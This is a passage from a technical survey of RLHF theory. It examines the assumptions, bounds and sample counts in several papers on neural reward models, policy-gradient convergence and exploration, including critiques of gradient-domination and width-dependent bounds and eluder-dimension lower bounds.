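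The second assumption is that the visited features are spread out. A hidden unit switches on or off when φ·w changes sign, so if few visited states lie near any boundary φ·w = 0, few units switch during training. Du and colleagues require that, for every direction v, the share of visited features with |φ·v| ≤ x is at most a constant times x/‖v‖. This must hold for every policy and every starting state and action. The assumption implies that the mean squared difference between a network and its linearisation is of order R³/√m.

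No problem with two or more features satisfies this assumption as stated. The starting state has a weight of at least 1 − γ in the distribution of visited states. If its features are (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), then φ·v is exactly 0 on at least 10% of visits when γ = 0.9, but the assumption allows less than 10% for small enough x. Du and colleagues call the condition standard in neural reinforcement learning, and it is reasonable for continuous distributions without such a fixed starting point. The proof could instead rely on the network's random initial weights, because for any given input a random unit is rarely close to switching. Counting the units that might switch then gives a squared difference of order m^(−1/3) instead of m^(−1/2).

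The third assumption bounds the neural transfer error, which is defined as in the linear case except that the best fit uses the gradient features ψ and weights within distance R of their initial values. Networks can help most here, because they can remove an error that a linear model keeps no matter how much data it has. In the earlier three-action example, the linear transfer error is 1.8, but an infinitely wide network fits the values exactly if its initial output is zero and R is at least about 71. However, this requires a large R, which also appears in the other terms of the bound.

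The theorem also keeps the condition on the baseline policy, now applied to sums of gradients along a trajectory.

### Maximum likelihood with a biased target

In the linear proof, the noise in each answer has mean zero because some parameter vector reproduces the reward exactly. A finite-width network has no such vector, so Du and colleagues compare the fitted weights with those of the closest reward that the linearised network can represent.

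1. A network with m random units approximates the infinite average with a root-mean-square error of order R/√m.
2. Because of this error, the answers no longer average out around the target. If the true reward gap is 1 and the closest representable gap is 0.9, the first option wins 73.1% of the time where the target predicts 71.1%. The discrepancy of 2 percentage points stays the same however many comparisons people make.
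3. Training uses the real network, whose gradients differ slightly from those of the linearised one. The likelihood loss is convex for the linearised network, so stochastic gradient descent comes close to its minimum, apart from an error of order m^(−1/4).
4. The curvature of the loss converts these errors into a distance between weights, as in the linear proof.

Ignoring constants and a small regularisation term, the distance in the norm set by the compared trajectories is at most

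κ√(md/M_HF) + κ × (bias from steps 1 and 2) + √(κ × error from step 3).

The third term is a strength of this analysis because it accounts for a finite number of training steps, which Verma and colleagues' theorem for neural dueling bandits does not.

The bias term is much larger than it needs to be. The bias in an answer is the difference between two values of the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼, so it is at most a quarter of the error in the reward gap. But the proof multiplies the error by e^(2W_τ), where W_τ is a high-probability bound on trajectory length. A later step uses M_HF to bound the ratio of a matrix's largest squared eigenvalue to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, although this ratio can't exceed 1. As a result, the bias term grows as the fourth root of the number of comparisons, even though the underlying bias does not grow.

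### The two theorems side by side

The proof bounds the output of every network by W = √m c̄ + R, where c̄ is the largest length of any unit's starting weight vector. The table compares Theorem 4.2, for PG-RLHF, with Theorem 5.2, for NN-PG-RLHF. It omits constants, logarithms, and the factors involving 1 − γ and the baseline constant. M_θ and M_μ are the numbers of training steps for the value and reward networks. The last column shows how each neural term depends on m with everything else fixed.

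| Source of error | PG-RLHF | NN-PG-RLHF | Dependence on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that the features cannot represent | √(A ε_bias) | √(A ε_bias), neural version | Not stated |
| Too few policy updates | W_A/√T | W/√T | m^(1/2) |
| Noise in the value regression | W_Q √(βN)/M_SGD^(1/4) | √(βNRW)/M_θ^(1/4) | m^(1/4) |
| Too few comparisons | √(κβW_Q Nd)/M_HF^(1/4) | √(κβWNmd)/M_HF^(1/4) | √κ m^(3/4) |
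| Inexact reward training | None, exact fit assumed | √(βWN) (κmdW_τR)^(1/4)/M_μ^(1/8) | κ^(1/4) m^(1/2) |
| Poorly explored states and actions | d/(Nβ) | md/(Nβ) | m |
| Finite width | None | Stated as m^(−1/16) | Shrinks, as stated |

Most terms in the neural bound match those in the linear bound, with md replacing d and W replacing a bound on values. For the linear case, Theorem 4.2 comes with settings that guarantee a suboptimality of ε, apart from transfer error, and these settings determine the number of samples needed. Theorem 5.2, for the neural case, provides no such settings or sample count. Du and colleagues say only that the suboptimality becomes small, up to the transfer and width errors, when the numbers of phases, updates, comparisons and training steps are large enough.

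In the full bound, the exploration term contains a logarithm that shrinks as m grows, so the term levels off at 2/((1 − γ)β). This limit is still more than twice the largest possible value of a policy, because β must be below 1 for any state to receive a bonus.

### The bound gets worse with width

The exponent −1/16 comes from two square roots. The network differs from its linearisation by an error of order m^(−1/4). This error enters the likelihood loss, and converting the loss into a distance between weights requires a square root, which gives m^(−1/8). Converting the reward error into an error in fitted values requires a second square root, which gives m^(−1/16). The projection argument from the linear setting would avoid the second square root. Replacing the spread assumption, which cannot hold, with the argument from random starting weights would weaken the rate from m^(−1/16) to m^(−1/24).

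With the stated exponent, halving the width error requires 2^16 = 65,536 times as many hidden units. This would only add computation if the other terms stayed the same, but the proof takes κ to be about e^(2W_τW), and W contains √m, so κ grows with m. The next table shows the most favourable case, with W_τ = 1, c̄ = 1 and R = 0.

| Width m | m^(−1/16) | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 91 |
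| 16 | 0.84 | 3,000 | 9 million |
| 256 | 0.71 | 10^14 | 10^28 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 10^56 | 10^111 |
| 65,536 | 0.50 | 10^222 | 10^445 |

The number of comparisons, M_HF, must grow as κ²m³ to keep the comparison term constant. Increasing the width m from one hidden unit to 65,536 halves the width error but multiplies that number by more than 10^440. With γ = 0.9, W_τ is at least 10, and κ is about 10^2,224 at 65,536 hidden units.

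The full bound in the appendix is worse still, because its width error is multiplied by √κ, by M_HF^(1/8), and by a further m^(1/2) from the dimension and W together. As printed, this term therefore grows with both the width and the number of comparisons. Two smaller linearisation errors from the value regression grow as m^(1/8). The only width error that shrinks as the width increases is a separate one of order m^(−1/4) from the policy network. No choice of settings brings the printed bound to zero, even if the transfer error is zero.

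The √m comes from bounding a network's output by the length of its gradient times the length of its weight vector. The starting weight vector has length up to √m c̄, so at a width of 65,536 with c̄ = 1, the bound allows outputs as large as 256. The actual starting output is a sum of m terms with random signs, divided by √m, and its typical size is below 0.6 at every width. The √m in the guarantees therefore doesn't mean that wide networks learn badly from comparisons.

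Starting the hidden units in cancelling pairs, as in the earlier kernel analysis, would remove the problem. The starting output would then be zero, and no weights within R of the start could produce an output above R, so R could replace W and κ would no longer depend on width. The effective dimension could similarly replace the number of weights, md, as it does for neural dueling bandits. With these changes and the tighter bias bound, the theorem would probably show that more width reduces the approximation error without requiring more comparisons. But κ would still be about e^(2W_τR), which is about 10^18 for R = 21 even when W_τ = 1.

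Du and colleagues tested only the linear algorithm and report no run of NN-PG-RLHF, so their experiment does not help to determine how loose the bound is.

### A reward that depends on the policy it produces

Gaur and colleagues start from a different problem. In online RLHF, the reward model determines the policy, which generates the trajectories that people compare next, but fitting the reward to existing data ignores this dependence. They present their analysis as the first to prove global convergence for RLHF with neural networks, though, as noted earlier, they overlook NN-PG-RLHF.

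Their formulation has two levels. Let φ now stand for the parameters of the reward network and λ for those of the policy. At the lower level, λ*(φ) is the policy that maximises the expected return J(λ, φ) under the current reward model. At the upper level, the reward parameters maximise

Φ(φ) = G(λ*(φ), φ),

where G scores how well the reward model predicts people's choices between trajectories from that policy. The score is minus the average probability that the model gives to the rejected trajectory, so it lies between −1 and 0.

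Differentiating Φ is difficult because λ*(φ) is the outcome of an entire training run. The exact derivative, or hypergradient, includes the rate at which the optimal policy changes with the reward parameters, and there is no known efficient way to compute that rate. The paper therefore uses a penalty method in which, for each reward, the policy maximises

G(λ, φ) − (J(λ*(φ), φ) − J(λ, φ))/σ.

(The printed formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would favour bad policies, but the definition of the penalised policy uses the correct sign.) When σ is small, the penalty for lost return is large, so the maximiser stays close to λ*(φ). For each reward update, the algorithm trains one policy to maximise J and another to maximise J + σG. The difference between their gradients with respect to φ, divided by σ, replaces the missing derivative. This works like a finite difference, using a small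 change in the objective to find which way the optimal policy moves.

### What the ε^(−7/2) bound measures

The algorithm makes T reward updates, each with K policy updates. Every policy update uses n observed transitions and B pairs of trajectories. The theorem bounds the squared gap (Φ* − Φ)², where Φ* is the highest achievable score, by terms of order

1/T² + 1/(σ²K²) + 1/(σ²n) + 1/B + σ² + ε_bias + ε_approx² + m^(−1/6)D⁷.

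The first five terms fall to ε when σ² = ε, T = ε^(−1/2), K = ε^(−1), B = ε^(−1) and n = ε^(−2). These settings require nKT = ε^(−7/2) transitions and BKT = ε^(−5/2) comparisons. Since ε is the squared gap, the two counts scale as the gap to the power −7 and −5 respectively. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 (ε = 0.01) requires 10 million transitions and 100,000 comparisons.

Gaur and colleagues compare their exponent of −7/2 with the −18 for PG-RLHF, but only the −18 is for the true value of the final policy. Theirs is for the score Φ, and a high score does not guarantee a high value. Suppose one action always leads to an outcome with reward 0.6, and another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or 0. The first action is better by 0.1 on average. Under the true reward, the optimal policy always takes it, so people compare identical outcomes, either answer is equally likely, and the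 score is −0.5. A reward model that wrongly rates the certain outcome at 0.4 makes the second action optimal. Half of the pairs then contain one good and one bad outcome, which makes people's choices easier to predict, and the score rises to about −0.45. The upper-level objective is therefore higher for the wrong reward and the worse policy. Replacing the score with the log-likelihood does not change this.

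The last three terms of the bound do not shrink as the algorithm collects more data. The first, ε_bias, measures how well the policy network's gradients can represent advantages on states that the optimal policy visits, so it plays the role of transfer error. The second, ε_approx, measures how well the value network can represent the result of one step of value updating. The third depends on the value network's width m and number of layers D. The squared gap cannot exceed 1, so, ignoring constants, this term is informative only if m is greater than D^42. This threshold is a width of about 4 trillion units for two layers and 10^42 for ten.

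The bound also seems to understate the remaining errors. The proof divides the error in the two policies' gradients by σ, and that error includes contributions from ε_bias, ε_approx and the width. The next line omits this division for all three contributions. Restoring it gives a bound containing ε_bias/σ² + σ², so making σ smaller eventually makes the bound worse. The best choice of σ leaves a bound of order √ε_bias on the squared gap. For ε_bias = 0.0001, the bound's floor rises from 0.0001 to about 0.02.

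### What gradient domination assumes away

The theorem's key assumption is weak gradient domination, which requires

√μ₁ × (Φ* − Φ(φ)) ≤ ‖∇Φ(φ)‖

for some μ₁ > 0 and every φ. Wherever the gradient is zero, the gap must also be zero. The objective therefore has no poor local maxima, saddle points or plateaus, and following the gradient leads to the best reward in the class. This removes by assumption the main difficulty of training a neural network.

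Ordinary networks violate the condition at some weights. For a reward model with one hidden unit, v × tanh(ux), the derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero at u = v = 0, although other weights usually fit better. Random initialisation avoids that point, but the assumption covers every point. The condition is easier to defend in the kernel regime. With fixed data, the log-likelihood of a linearised reward network is concave in the weights. The gap to the best log-likelihood is then at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the best weights, and inside a ball of radius R that distance is at most 2R. The wide-network argument therefore proves the condition for fixed data, while Gaur and colleagues assume it for data that change with the policy.

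They argue that the condition is weaker than the strong version in earlier work on two-level problems and similar to standard assumptions in that field. It is indeed weaker, since it allows the objective to be very flat near its maximum. They make the same assumption about the combined policy objective J + σG.

For policies, the constant μ in the gradient domination condition can also hide the difficulty of exploration. In a combination lock with ten actions at each of H steps and a reward only at the end, a uniformly random policy succeeds with probability 10^(−H), so the gradient of its return is about that small, while the gap to the best policy is large. The condition can hold at that policy only if √μ is of order 10^(−H), and the bound's omitted constants grow as 1/√μ. PG-RLHF and NN-PG-RLHF avoid this dependence with an exploration bonus, which Gaur and colleagues' algorithm does not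 have.

Two further assumptions fit neural networks poorly. One is that moving the policy's parameters in any direction changes the action probabilities by at least a minimum amount on average. Adding the same constant to every action's score in a softmax policy leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any network with a free offset for each action violates this assumption. So does any network with more weights than state-action pairs, which conflicts with the paper's argument that ε_bias goes to zero for overparameterised networks.

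The other assumption requires the distance from a policy's parameters to the optimal ones to be at most a constant times the gap between that policy's return and the optimal return. Near a smooth maximum, the gap shrinks like the square of the distance, so no fixed constant works all the way to the maximum. At a distance of 0.01, for example, the gap may be around 0.0001. The assumption can therefore hold only if the best parameters lie on the edge of the allowed region. It also rules out two different sets of weights that give the same optimal policy, but swapping two hidden units in a network produces such a pair.

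### Later work

Another way to avoid a linear reward is to have no reward model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes two algorithms that do this for problems with safety constraints. Both invert the preference model to turn win probabilities into reward gaps. One uses these gaps to estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average. The other perturbs the policy and estimates the gradient from the resulting differences. The paper proves global convergence in discounted problems and allows comparisons between trajectories of different lengths.

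This removes the need for reward realizability, but inverting the sigmoid still magnifies errors when reward gaps are large, so the curvature factor matters here too. The paper, like Gaur and colleagues, lists Du and colleagues among those who assume a linear reward.

Linear rewards also remain common in newer theory, and Li and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption as widely used. Other researchers keep the neural reward but analyse it alone. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for deep reward estimators, and the bound depends explicitly on the network's architecture.

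## What can be proved for deep networks without the wide-network approximation?

Statistical learning theory can bound the error of a deep reward model without requiring its weights to stay near their starting values. The analyst treats the network as one member of a large class of functions and assumes, without proof, that gradient descent finds the member that best fits the comparisons. Under this assumption, the error goes to zero for any smooth reward as the number of comparisons grows. But with hundreds of input coordinates, the error falls so slowly that a linear model often has the better guarantee, even when more data can't remove all of the linear model's error.

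### Counting the functions in a class

Training chooses a reward function after seeing the data, so the chosen function may fit well partly by luck. For a single function fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, the average loss over 10,000 comparisons is within 0.014 of its expected value with probability 95%. For the same guarantee to cover a million functions at once, their individual failure probabilities must add up to at most 5%. This widens the margin from 0.014 to only 0.030, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of functions.

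A class of networks contains infinitely many functions, many of them nearly identical. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within ε of one of them. For a linear reward with d features, the logarithm of the covering number is about d log(1/ε). For ReLU networks, Luo and colleagues use a bound on this logarithm that is proportional to the depth times the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. A fully connected network of width W and depth D has about W²D weights, so with n comparisons the statistical error is of order WD/√n.

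### A rate for smooth rewards

A larger network has a larger statistical error but a smaller approximation error. Luo and colleagues assume that the reward is Hölder smooth, which roughly means that it has β bounded derivatives in its d input coordinates. A network can then approximate it with error of order (WD)^(−2β/d). The two errors are equal when WD is of order n^(d/(2d + 4β)), and both are then of order n^(−β/(d + 2β)), which is the paper's bound on the squared error of the fitted reward. For β = 2 and d = 10 the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons.

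The theorem also specifies the network's size. For β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, the network is about a million units wide and 290,000 layers deep, with 3 × 10^17 weights. WD/√n is then about 300 million, and it falls below 1 only after about 10^72 comparisons. The theorem therefore describes how fast the error eventually falls, but gives no usable error bound for a real dataset.

The networks in the paper's experiments were far smaller, with 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096. They learned a sinusoidal reward with ten input coordinates from 16,384 comparisons. As the networks grew, the loss from choosing wrong actions first fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to statistical error, but larger networks can also be harder to train, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

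*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) had already proved a faster rate for networks that take a fixed embedding of the prompt and response as input. When rewards are bounded, its theorem gives an error of order n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), up to logarithmic factors. This error is the KL divergence between true and predicted win probabilities, which bounds the squared error in reward gaps up to factors of κ. The exponent is twice as large because the proof bounds the statistical error by a term of order log(covering number)/n, without the square root. Halving the error then takes 11 times as many comparisons instead of 128. A classical result for regression shows that no method can achieve a better exponent over all β-smooth functions, so a faster rate would require assumptions beyond smoothness.

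Luo and colleagues also assume a finite set of actions and a dataset that links them all through comparisons. A link that rests on a single comparison is too weak, as in the earlier four-action example. Even when people compare every pair equally often, the bound on the squared error grows as the number of actions to the power 1.5. The bound therefore suits a small set of actions better than the responses of a language model. The condition also needs strengthening, because it counts comparisons over the whole dataset. If people compare actions 1 and 2 on half of the prompts and actions 2 and 3 on the other half, the counts link all three actions, but no prompt has data on all three.

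### Clear preferences

Errors in the reward matter to a greedy policy only if they change which action ranks first. The margin-type condition of Luo and colleagues limits how often the top two actions are close. For every t between 0 and ½, the share of prompts on which the best action beats a given alternative with probability below ½ + t must be at most c·t^(α/(1 − α)), where c is a constant. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means clearer preferences. If the best action's win probability is uniformly distributed between ½ and 1, the share is 2t, so α = ½. With α = 0.9, the share falls as t⁹, so near-ties are very rare.

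Under this condition, the suboptimality of the greedy policy is at most a constant times the squared reward error to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The power is ⅓ without the condition and approaches 1 as α approaches 1. A small change to the proof raises the power to 1/(2 − α), which is ½ without the condition. The published proof assumes the largest possible loss on every prompt where the reward error is large, but the loss on a prompt can't exceed the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one.

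The squared-error bound is proportional to κ, so it also gets larger when preferences are clearer. κ can be as low as about 5 if the best action wins 75% of the time, but it is at least 101 if the best action wins 99% of the time.

To test the role of clarity, Luo and colleagues redrew the win probabilities for between 10% and 80% of their training comparisons at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The learned policy performed worse as they corrupted more labels. However, corrupting labels does not change the true reward, so it does not change how close the best two actions are on the test prompts. The experiment shows that ambiguous labels do harm, but it does not test the predicted dependence on α.

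### Deep and linear rates compared

The table shows the rates for a million comparisons and β = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The input dimension is either 10, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, or 768, as in the last hidden layer of GPT-2 small. The last row combines Sun and colleagues' rate with the improved power.

| Bound on suboptimality | d = 10 | d = 768 | Factor in comparisons to halve it, d = 10 | Same, d = 768 |
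|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct linear model, √(d/n) | 0.003 | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| Luo and colleagues, no margin condition | 0.52 | 0.99 | 2 million | 10^349 |
| Luo and colleagues, α near 1 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 128 | 10^116 |
| Faster rate and improved power, α near 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 11 | 10^58 |

Suppose a misspecified linear model has a permanent suboptimality of 0.1. With ten input coordinates, the bound of Luo and colleagues falls below 0.1 after 10^21 comparisons without the margin condition, and after 10 million with α near 1. The combined bound in the last row falls below 0.1 after about 3,200 comparisons. With 768 coordinates, the combined bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until 10^193 comparisons, so the linear model has the better guarantee at any feasible sample size.

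The permanent loss can also be zero when the linear model is wrong. If the true reward is the cube of a single feature x, a linear fit gets the reward gaps wrong but still ranks higher x above lower x, so the greedy policy is optimal. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. A linear model fails when the reward peaks in the middle of the feature's range, as with the earlier preference for medium-length responses.

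These comparisons are between guarantees, and a real network may do much better than its guarantee. For example, 768-dimensional embeddings may lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. Rates that depend on the surface's dimension exist for ordinary regression, but neither of these theorems uses such structure.

### General reward classes and trajectory coverage

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic guarantee from linear rewards to any class of reward models of limited size, as measured by the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions that bound a reward model's predicted probabilities from below and above for every possible comparison. The bracketing number M is the smallest number of brackets of width 1/n needed to cover the whole class. For linear rewards, log M is of order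 d log n.

The FREEHAND algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum, then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance over these functions.

1. Take the upper function of any bracket and divide the probability it gives to the observed answers by the true probability. The expected value of this ratio is at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. The ratio is therefore unlikely to be large, and adding up the failure probabilities over M brackets shows that no reward function beats the truth by more than about log M in log-likelihood. The true reward therefore stays in the set.
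2. Every function in the set predicts win probabilities with a mean squared error of order log M/n.
3. Converting probabilities into reward gaps multiplies this by κ².
4. Pessimism leaves only the error on the target policy, as in the linear proof.

The suboptimality is at most of order Cκ√(log M/n), where C is a coverage coefficient. Each reward function in the class has an average error on the gap between the target policy and a reference distribution, and a root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. In the linear case, C is at most the coverage norm of Zhu and colleagues, so the theorem recovers their result up to logarithmic factors. A richer class worsens the bound because it raises log M and contains more functions that fit the data but err elsewhere.

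If the function class contains every possible function, C can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. For example, suppose the data come from a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability for 20 steps, and the target policy is deterministic. The largest ratio is then 2 at each step but 2^20, about a million, for the whole trajectory.

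Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough to learn a good policy from preferences between trajectories. Suppose there are two steps with actions a and b, and the data contain only the trajectories (a, b) and (b, a). One candidate reward gives 1 for each a, and another gives 1 for each b. Both trajectories total 1 under either candidate, so people choose between them at random and their answers can't show which candidate is correct. But the best policy is (a, a) under the first candidate and (b, b) under the second, and any policy falls at least 1 short of the best under one of them. If the data included a numerical reward for each step, the learner could solve the problem, because every action appears at every step.

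People may instead judge the long-run value of single actions. Zhu and colleagues left pessimism as an open problem for this case, and Zhan and colleagues replace it with a margin condition. If the best action's value always exceeds that of every other action by at least a fixed amount, the greedy policy needs about 1/ε comparisons to come within ε of optimal, and the data have to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits.

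The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, so its bound includes no approximation error. The bound also becomes uninformative for large networks, because the standard bound on log M is at least of the order of the number of weights. For a reward model with seven billion weights, the guarantee would require more than seven billion comparisons. Such models learn from far fewer, and counting functions cannot explain why.

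### Bounding the error in the weights

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error bound can shrink to zero for some smooth nonlinear reward classes, which Zhu and colleagues had left as an open question.

The floor in Zhu and colleagues' bound came from the extra curvature term, where they bounded every product of noise and second derivative by its largest size. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise has mean zero. At the true weights the average of these products shrinks as 1/√n, and elsewhere it grows at most in proportion to the distance from them. The length x of the weight error then satisfies

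a₁x − a₂x² ≤ a₀,

where a₀ is of order √(d/n) and d is now the number of weights. Either x is below the smaller root, which goes to zero, or it is above the larger root, which does not. To exclude the second case, the theorem requires all weight vectors to lie in a sufficiently small ball.

The theorem also requires the gradients of the compared reward gaps to vary in every direction of weight space. No ordinary network with two or more units in a hidden layer can satisfy all of these conditions as n grows. Swapping two different units in that layer gives an equivalent weight vector of the same length, so the data can't single out the true one. If the units are identical, the gradient never varies in some direction.

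The paper's bound relies on limits on the number of weights, the radius of the ball and the derivatives. Together these limits bound the covering number, so they restrict the complexity of the reward class, although the paper presents the bound as free of such restrictions. For the 84-weight network in the paper's experiment, setting all the derivative limits to 1 forces the radius of the ball below about 0.00002. No two reward functions in the class then differ by more than 0.00005 on any trajectory.

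Chen and colleagues propose collecting comparisons in the direction where the gradients vary least. They tested this rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, starting from 100 comparisons. The reward model predicted 77% of preferences correctly after they added 50 trajectories chosen at random, and 96% when they chose the trajectories by the rule instead. This supports the rule for a small network, even though the theorem behind it does not apply to a network of that size.

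### From measured score to true score

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a policy that developers have already trained and scored. The score is an average over n prompts with K responses each. Each response contributes its learned reward minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is a weight times the log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies. Developers often clip this log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that rare extreme values don't destabilise training. Their theorem bounds the difference between this score and the true objective by three terms.

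- Sampling error comes from finitely many prompts and responses. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, a penalty weight of 0.05 and τ = 10, it is at most 0.044 with probability 95%.
- Reward shift error is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times a coverage factor. The square of this factor is the average, over the policy's responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the reward data.
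- Clipping error is the penalty weight times the average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio. It does not shrink with more data.

The second term can easily be much larger than the first. The earlier answer, with a probability of 30% under the policy and 0.1% in the data, gives a coverage factor of about 9.5. If the reward model's error on its own data is 0.1, the shift term is 0.95, which is nearly the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. Scoring more prompts does not reduce it.

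The bound also suggests how to choose the threshold τ. A lower threshold reduces sampling error but distorts the penalty more. In this example, the sum of sampling error and distortion is smallest when clipping affects about 4.4% of responses. With more prompts, the best threshold is higher.

The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is good, because a bad policy can have an accurate score. It also takes the reward model's error as given rather than deriving it from the number of comparisons. That error includes any constant offset in the reward, even though such an offset is harmless.

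When the policy depends on the scored prompts, Tang and colleagues add a term to their bound on the sampling error: the KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training and a distribution fixed beforehand. Choosing among 100 saved versions of a model adds at most log 100, about 4.6, which has little effect on the bound. For full training, the divergence can be far larger. If the fixed distribution is Gaussian and training moves each of seven billion weights by 1% of the Gaussian's standard deviation, the divergence is at least 350,000. With 10,000 prompts, the bound then exceeds the range of possible scores.

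### Does training find the best fit?

Luo and colleagues leave optimisation out of their study, and Chen and colleagues assume an exact solution to their constrained likelihood problem. Tang and colleagues model stochastic gradient descent, but only as random motion around a stable local optimum that they assume training has reached. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. They suggest a practical version that alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward, but they give no guarantee that it converges.

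Sun and colleagues are the most explicit about imperfect training. They call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum, and their theorem includes the gap between the trained network's loss and the lowest loss in the class. This gap must be no larger than the statistical rate. For β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, that rate is about 0.02 before constants and logarithms. Their class also limits the number of nonzero weights, which ordinary gradient descent does not enforce.

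The proof of Zhan and colleagues can similarly accommodate an imperfect fit. If training stops short of the maximum log-likelihood by an average of 0.01 per comparison, the bound on the squared error in reward gaps rises by about 0.01κ², or 0.9 for κ = 9.5. These theorems therefore still hold when training is inexact, but using them requires a bound on how far the training loss is above the lowest loss in the class, and that lowest loss is usually unknown.

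Held-out comparisons can be used to estimate a trained network's error without assumptions about smoothness, the network's size or how it was trained. Suppose two people independently judge each held-out pair. Half their disagreement rate estimates the mean squared error that perfect predictions would have. If they disagree on 40% of pairs and the network's mean squared prediction error is 0.21, its win probabilities have a mean squared error of about 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. This method cannot predict how much more data would help. It also applies only to pairs like those in the held-out set, so a guarantee for a policy that produces different responses still requires a coverage condition.

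## Why is exploration harder beyond linear features?

Held-out comparisons cannot measure how good an option is if nothing like it appears in the data, so a learner that wants the best option has to try new ones. With a linear reward in d features, roughly d well-chosen options determine the value of all the others. With a neural reward, even one with a single hidden unit, the best option can lie in a region so small that finding it takes exponentially many tries. Theorems for general reward classes assume this does not happen. These theorems have improved more in their dependence on the curvature factor κ, which no longer multiplies the leading term of the best regret bounds.

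### Counting the surprises

Most exploration algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they choose an option that could still be the best given the answers so far. If the option turns out worse than hoped, the learner has still gained information. Regret stays small as long as the learner can choose such disappointing options only a limited number of times, and the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures that number.

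The version that Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) use in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* starts from a true reward f* and a tolerance ε. It is the largest m for which there are options x₁, …, x_m and functions f₁, …, f_m in the class such that, for every i,

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε².

The function fᵢ fits everything seen before option i but is still wrong about option i. The eluder dimension is the largest m over all f* in the class and all tolerances of at least ε. An optimistic learner's regret over T rounds is of order √(T × eluder dimension × log covering number).

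For linear rewards, if fᵢ must match f* exactly on the earlier options, it can differ at xᵢ only if xᵢ is linearly independent of them, so m is at most d. With a tolerance, the determinant argument from the elliptical potential lemma gives nearly the same bound. The argument assumes that all options have length at most 1 and all parameter vectors have length at most R. It uses the matrix formed by summing xⱼxⱼᵀ over earlier options and adding ε²/(4R²) times the identity. Measured in this matrix, the squared difference between the parameters of fᵢ and f* is at most 2ε². An error above ε at xᵢ therefore requires the novelty of xᵢ to exceed ½, and each such option multiplies the determinant by more than 1.5. The bound on option length limits how much the determinant can grow, so m is at most of order d log(R/ε). For d = 10, R = 2 and ε = 0.01, this argument allows at most 386 surprises.

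### One hidden unit

Now let the reward be a single ReLU unit with a bias, max(0, θ·x + b). Choose a set of unit vectors no two of which have an inner product above 1 − ε. For each vector u in the set, define the unit

f_u(x) = max(0, u·x − (1 − ε)).

The function f_u outputs ε at u and zero at every other vector in the set. It is positive only on a small cap of the sphere centred on u, and no cap contains the centre of another. If the true reward is zero at every vector in the set, a learner that has tried all but one of them, whichever one is left, still cannot determine whether the reward there is zero or ε.

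A high-dimensional sphere can hold a huge number of such vectors. Li and colleagues give a lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2) on the eluder dimension. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, we can calculate from the area of the caps that the set can contain at least 350 million vectors, compared with 386 surprises for a linear reward.

### Is the problem hard, or only the proof?

A large eluder dimension makes one upper bound useless, but it does not by itself mean that learning is slow. The eluder dimension is defined by the worst possible sequence of options, which a sensible learner may never choose.

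Learning is slow, however, for a unit with a bias. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension d to find the global maximum, even when rewards contain no noise. In one of its examples, the reward is max(0, θ·x − 0.9), where θ is an unknown unit vector and x can be any unit vector. The best option, x = θ, has a reward of 0.1, and almost all others have a reward of zero. Each reward of zero rules out only the values of θ in a small cap around the option tried, so n tries rule out at most n caps.

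| Input dimension d | Share of options with a positive reward | Tries needed for an even chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 12,500 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 72 million | 36 million |
| 50 | 1 in 7 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 |

Multiplying the unit by 10 would raise the best reward to 1 without enlarging the region. Comparisons make the search harder still. At the original best reward of 0.1, the best option beats a zero-reward option only 52.5% of the time, so the learner would have to repeat each comparison hundreds of times.

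Dong and colleagues state that the number of samples grows as ε^(−(d−2)), where ε is the accuracy, but that exponent is too large when the weights have length 1. A bump of height ε then has a radius of about √(2ε), so a grid of order ε^(−(d−1)/2) options is sure to include one inside it, and a few more samples inside the bump determine the unit exactly. The number of samples still grows exponentially with d.

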